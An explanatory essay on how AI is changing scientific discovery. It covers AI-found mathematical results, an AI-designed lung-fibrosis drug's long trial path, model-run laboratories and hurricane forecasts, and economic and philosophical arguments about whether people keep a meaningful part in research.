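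On 24 November, OpenAI released two results about linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. One was an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. People had posed both problems decades earlier. Sophie Huiberts and Gil Kalai wrote about the work for other researchers by the end of the month, in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" and "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False", respectively.

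### Ten years for one drug

A proof checker can't determine whether a drug works, and finding out can take a long time. One example is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, calls it the first drug from generative AI to reach a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval.

Insilico's scientists chose the disease. Software searched biological data for proteins that might drive the scarring and picked one called TNIK. Other software proposed molecules that could block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of these molecules. The company selected its drug candidate about 18 months after it began, compared with the two and a half to four years it considers usual.

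| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein and design the drug | 2019 to early 2021 | 1½ years |
| Test safety in animals and healthy volunteers | Early 2021 to mid-2023 | 2½ years |
| Small trial in patients | Mid-2023 to late 2024 | 1½ years |
| Prepare the large trial | Late 2024 to September 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| Run the large trial and seek approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

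The last row is a forecast. In Insilico's September 2026 announcement of the first Phase 3 patient, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. The whole path would then take nearly eleven years. Even if AI had finished the first stage in an afternoon, the drug would still have needed more than nine years.

The small trial shows why the later stages can't be skipped. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The result is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. More thinking about the same 71 patients would not have settled whether the drug works,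 so doctors need to test it in more patients and follow them for longer.

### A laboratory run by a model

Experiments can go much faster when robots do them. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins with the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch.

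After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making a test protein was 40 per cent below the best earlier result. People set the goal, provided the laboratory, loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures that the robots followed.

This is a much more complete loop than the one that produced rentosertib, because the model could learn from each failure and try again. It could also test an average of about 6,000 mixtures per round, which made up for the wait. But the task suited automation unusually well, because each mixture could be judged by how much protein it produced for the money, and a bad one wasted only a few drops of liquid. OpenAI's result was for one protein, so the best mixture may not work as well for others.

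### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts take longer to check than mathematical results but less time than medical ones. A forecaster must wait up to five days to check a five-day forecast, but a model can train on past storms without waiting. Google DeepMind trained its experimental cyclone model partly on records of nearly 5,000 storms from 45 years. People had gathered those records using satellites and aircraft.

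"AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (AFP, November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools, but its own forecasters still issue the official forecast.

Forecasters don't always improve on the model. "The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition" (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared the model with the official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well. Part of one season is a small sample. But if the pattern holds, people's main contribution to the track forecast may soon be taking responsibility for it and explaining it to those in danger, rather than making it more accurate.

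### Where AI works nearly alone

AI has needed the least help where its mistakes were quick and safe to detect. A model working on 3-SAT can discard a thousand bad ideas without harming anyone, and a computer can check the one that remains. But it may take years of trials to show that an AI's idea for a drug was wrong, and patients bear some of the risk.

Hurricane models had decades of records to learn from and became very good despite the wait, so speed isn't the whole explanation. A new drug has no such records, because nobody has taken it before. The Unique Games Conjecture needed no new data, since everything required to settle it follows from existing definitions.

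An exact question also helps. Khot had stated his conjecture precisely, and it was either true or false. But before anyone can test a treatment for scarred lungs, someone has to decide whether success means breathing out more air, feeling better or living longer, and how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's model had these advantages for most of the 4,000 problems it tried, yet it failed on more than nine in ten. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still expects that settling whether P equals NP will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

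## Does better AI leave people any part in discovery?

Fortnow may be wrong about P and NP, and AI may go on to solve every problem that mathematicians have posed. People would lose their part in discovery only if several other things were also true. The argument that they will lose it runs:

1. AI will outperform people at every research task.
2. Institutions will give each task to whoever does it best.
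3. Teams of people and AI will do no better than AI alone.

It follows that people will contribute nothing to discovery.

This argument covers only some of the ways people could be sidelined. If AI is better at everything and institutions act on that, people will stop producing most results. If people also add nothing to a team, they will no longer be necessary for discovery. But they could still understand the answers, as a student can follow a proof she could never have found, and they could still choose the questions. AI may become better at predicting which questions will be fruitful, but whether to spend a budget on malaria or on prime numbers depends on what people want.

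### The last tenth of the work

AI does not yet outperform people at every research task. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine in ten of the problems it tried, but this is poor evidence of a human advantage because mathematicians had failed on all of them. Better evidence comes from whole projects, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested earlier in 2026 dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. Anthropic describes research taste, which includes knowing when an approach is a dead end, as a human advantage "for now". It thinks AI may simply learn this skill later than others, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny.

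AI can speed up a project far more if it can do every task than if it can do only nearly every task. Suppose a project takes 100 days, people must do 10 per cent of the work, and AI does the rest 100 times faster. The human part still takes 10 days and the AI part takes 0.9, so the project runs about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could run at most 10 times faster.

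| Share of the work that only people can do | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |

In the first case, people do a tenth of the original work but take up 92 per cent of the time. The project still needs them, but the laboratory has a strong reason to replace them. Giving AI the last tenth would cut the project from 10.9 days to one day. If the AI were 10,000 times faster, the same change would cut the project from 10 days to about 15 minutes. A laboratory therefore gains more from replacing the remaining people as AI gets better at the rest of the work.

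Code review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, shows how this can begin. Claude now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, but by that estimate Claude would have missed most of them too, so the company still has good reason to keep both engineers and Claude reviewing code.

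The same essay cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. If he was right, and AI did everything except the inspiration, research could run at most 100 times faster.

Even with no human work left, some delays would remain, such as the years of follow-up in the rentosertib trial.

### Weak links

Economists call a step that holds back everything else a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

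Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the economy around this idea. Total output depends on many tasks, and a parameter σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is ½, the simplest version of their formula becomes:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

Y is total output, and each numbered Y is the output of one task. If ten tasks each have an output of 1, total output is 0.1. If machines raise nine of them to 100, total output rises to about 0.92, the same ninefold gain as in the 100-day project and for the same reason.

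In the model, most past growth came from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped doing this in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

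Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast the weak links disappear. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. History may be a poor guide to how long they will last. Earlier machines could not choose a hypothesis at all, so that bottleneck remained despite decades of faster computers. AI systems already propose hypotheses, but it is unclear how soon they will do it well enough to remove the bottleneck.

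### Who gets the work?

AI that is better than people at everything does not necessarily put them out of work. Suppose that in one hour an AI can check 1,000 proofs or assess 10 new research questions, while a person can check one proof or assess one question. By assessing one question, the person frees the AI to check 100 more proofs, whereas the person could have checked only one in that time. If the AI has more work than it can finish, the laboratory gets the most done by having the person assess questions.

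Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817. An institution can have good reason not to give a task to whoever does it best, but the person's work may still be worth little. An hour of it saves the AI six minutes. The compute for Anthropic's agents cost $22.50 an hour in their safety experiment, and at that rate six minutes is worth $2.25.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work and that compute will keep growing. He separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, from work that people may value but growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts and hospitality.

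Restrepo argues that the economy would eventually use computers for every essential task, including those in science. If AI and people divided the essential work according to what each does relatively well, AI's part would keep growing with compute, while the human part would stay about the same size and limit growth. People could still do some of this work alongside AI, but nobody would pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do it.

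At that point human work adds to AI's work instead of multiplying it. If research output were the number of people times the amount of AI, losing half the people would halve the output. But when the two are added and AI supplies nearly all of the total, losing half the people barely changes it. As Restrepo puts it, "we would not be missed," though people would still take part in discovery.

Workers could still be better off in his model, because total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed, although workers' share of all income would fall towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident about wages. They point out that workers today start from a partly automated economy, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

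Restrepo also concludes that automating science need not cause an explosion. In his model, technology's long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows by 30 per cent a year, technology grows by 10 per cent. But he takes the growth of compute as given, so the model leaves out one of the loops that could cause an explosion, in which better technology makes compute grow faster.

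Institutions may also keep people in research posts because of regulation and slow adoption, the reasons Cunningham and colleagues give. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision estimating that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But a laboratory might prefer a slightly worse AI that costs a hundredth as much as a person, so people could lose a task before AI is better at it.

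### Do people improve the team?

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs who were good at using chess software won an online tournament in which grandmasters also competed.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Ken Regan, compares such teams with computers playing alone. Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge games from 2005 to 2008, the teams' best years, and found that their advantage depended on the measure. Teams had 85 of the top 100 performances when he ranked them by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of average error.

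By 2017, however, a computer playing alone won a major tournament of this kind, and the best team that included a person came third. Correspondence chess players, who have days to consider each move and may use computers, had a similar experience. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by finding moves that the programs of the time missed. Programs based on neural networks largely ended this. He won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In some strong events, every game is now drawn.

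Those draws don't prove that people add nothing. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so once both players have excellent programs, even a good human idea may not change the result. Research has no such limit, because solving one problem usually leads to others.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

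In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they scored 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. If the people's and the AI's mistakes on the reviews were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time, so they could have done much better together by knowing whose answer to trust.

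Newer AI has not changed the average result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but in the experiments that also tested AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The agents may have misread some studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

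*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is more encouraging. It analyses how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right. They improved by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71 per cent alone, and by 16 with a weaker model that scored 39 per cent. They also improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

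The best solo performers weren't always the best with AI. People who were good at working out what information the AI had gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. But both models are old, and neither was much better than the people. The result shows that a team can outperform either partner alone, but it doesn't show that this will hold when AI is much stronger.

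Practice might help people work better with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found tentative signs that teams did better when people learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they did not. These findings are discouraging for research in which feedback takes years.

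The claim that teams of people and AI will do no better than AI alone is therefore false as a general rule today. But it could become true if AI becomes better at every research task, because people have usually made the results worse when the AI was the stronger partner. Their best chance of contributing would then be to do separate parts of the work instead of overruling the AI's decisions.

### Understanding what machines find

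In "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a very short story that Nature published in 2000, Ted Chiang imagined people who no longer make discoveries. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries, and ordinary scientists try to interpret their work.

The editorial argues that human research is still worthwhile because people might pursue questions that would never occur to metahumans, such as how to gradually raise ordinary adults to the metahuman level. It also reminds readers that people no more intelligent than they are invented the technology that created metahumans. In Chiang's story, people produce almost no results and science doesn't need them, but they still choose some questions and understand some answers.

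The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that any mind can explain. In his view, a mind could surpass ours in speed and memory, but we can extend both with computers.

The strongest objection is that people can follow an argument without understanding it. Someone could read the whole Riemann proof, accept every step and still not see why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch could answer that such a proof is not yet a good explanation and that people can create a better one. People posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, which supports his answer.

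Even if people can understand every result in principle, they may not have time to. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. If ten teams worked on them and each took three months per problem, they would need more than nine years, and AI would meanwhile keep producing new results. People would have to choose which answers were worth understanding, and most would not be understood by anyone.

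People may also think they understand more than they do, as the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024). A scientist who gets accurate predictions from an AI may wrongly believe she can explain them. She may think she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is exploring only those that AI can test. She may also treat the AI as neutral when it reflects its makers' choices. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. They draw on research about how people think, but do not measure how often scientists make these mistakes.

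Some data suggest that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

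Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. The study can't show how much of the difference AI caused, since ambitious scientists may have adopted it first. The study also began before AI agents could run research projects. A fall of less than 5 per cent is modest, but if every scientist has good reason to use AI, no individual will have much reason to prevent the fall.

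AI can also widen research by supplying data that scientists lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar increase. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to papers that are more novel and more often cited, but finds that the effect depends on how scientists use it. AI therefore doesn't have to narrow science, and much may depend on whether it fills gaps in the data or only makes it more rewarding to work where data already exist.

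### Finding out and being told

Most people would lose little if they could only learn about discoveries and never make them. Almost everyone who understands evolution learned about it from someone else. Mainly scientists and people who hope to become scientists would feel the loss. Some people at Anthropic already do. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything works, "nothing I do matters". Another missed the small favours people used to ask of one another and now ask of Claude (Anthropic published both remarks).

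In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if machines could do everything better than people. One of his answers is that people could adopt goals they cannot hand over to a machine. A golfer who wants to complete the course by her own skill gains nothing by having a robot play for her. A mathematician could try to prove a theorem without looking at the machine's proof, and would still experience the difficulty, the false starts and the moment when the proof makes sense.

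A critic can reply that this would turn research into a hobby. Part of the satisfaction of finding a cure is that patients need it. A scientist could still feel proud of rediscovering a cure that a machine had already found, but no patient would be better off.

Thompson and colleagues offer some support for Bostrom's answer. People watch athletes partly because they are human, so a faster machine is no substitute. The researchers also suggest that as people grow richer, they may want work that lets them create and learn, which full automation would take away. But sport is a special case because human effort is much of what spectators want. Human chess has survived because tournaments can ban computers without harming anyone, whereas a hospital that refused a cure because a machine had found it would be letting patients die.
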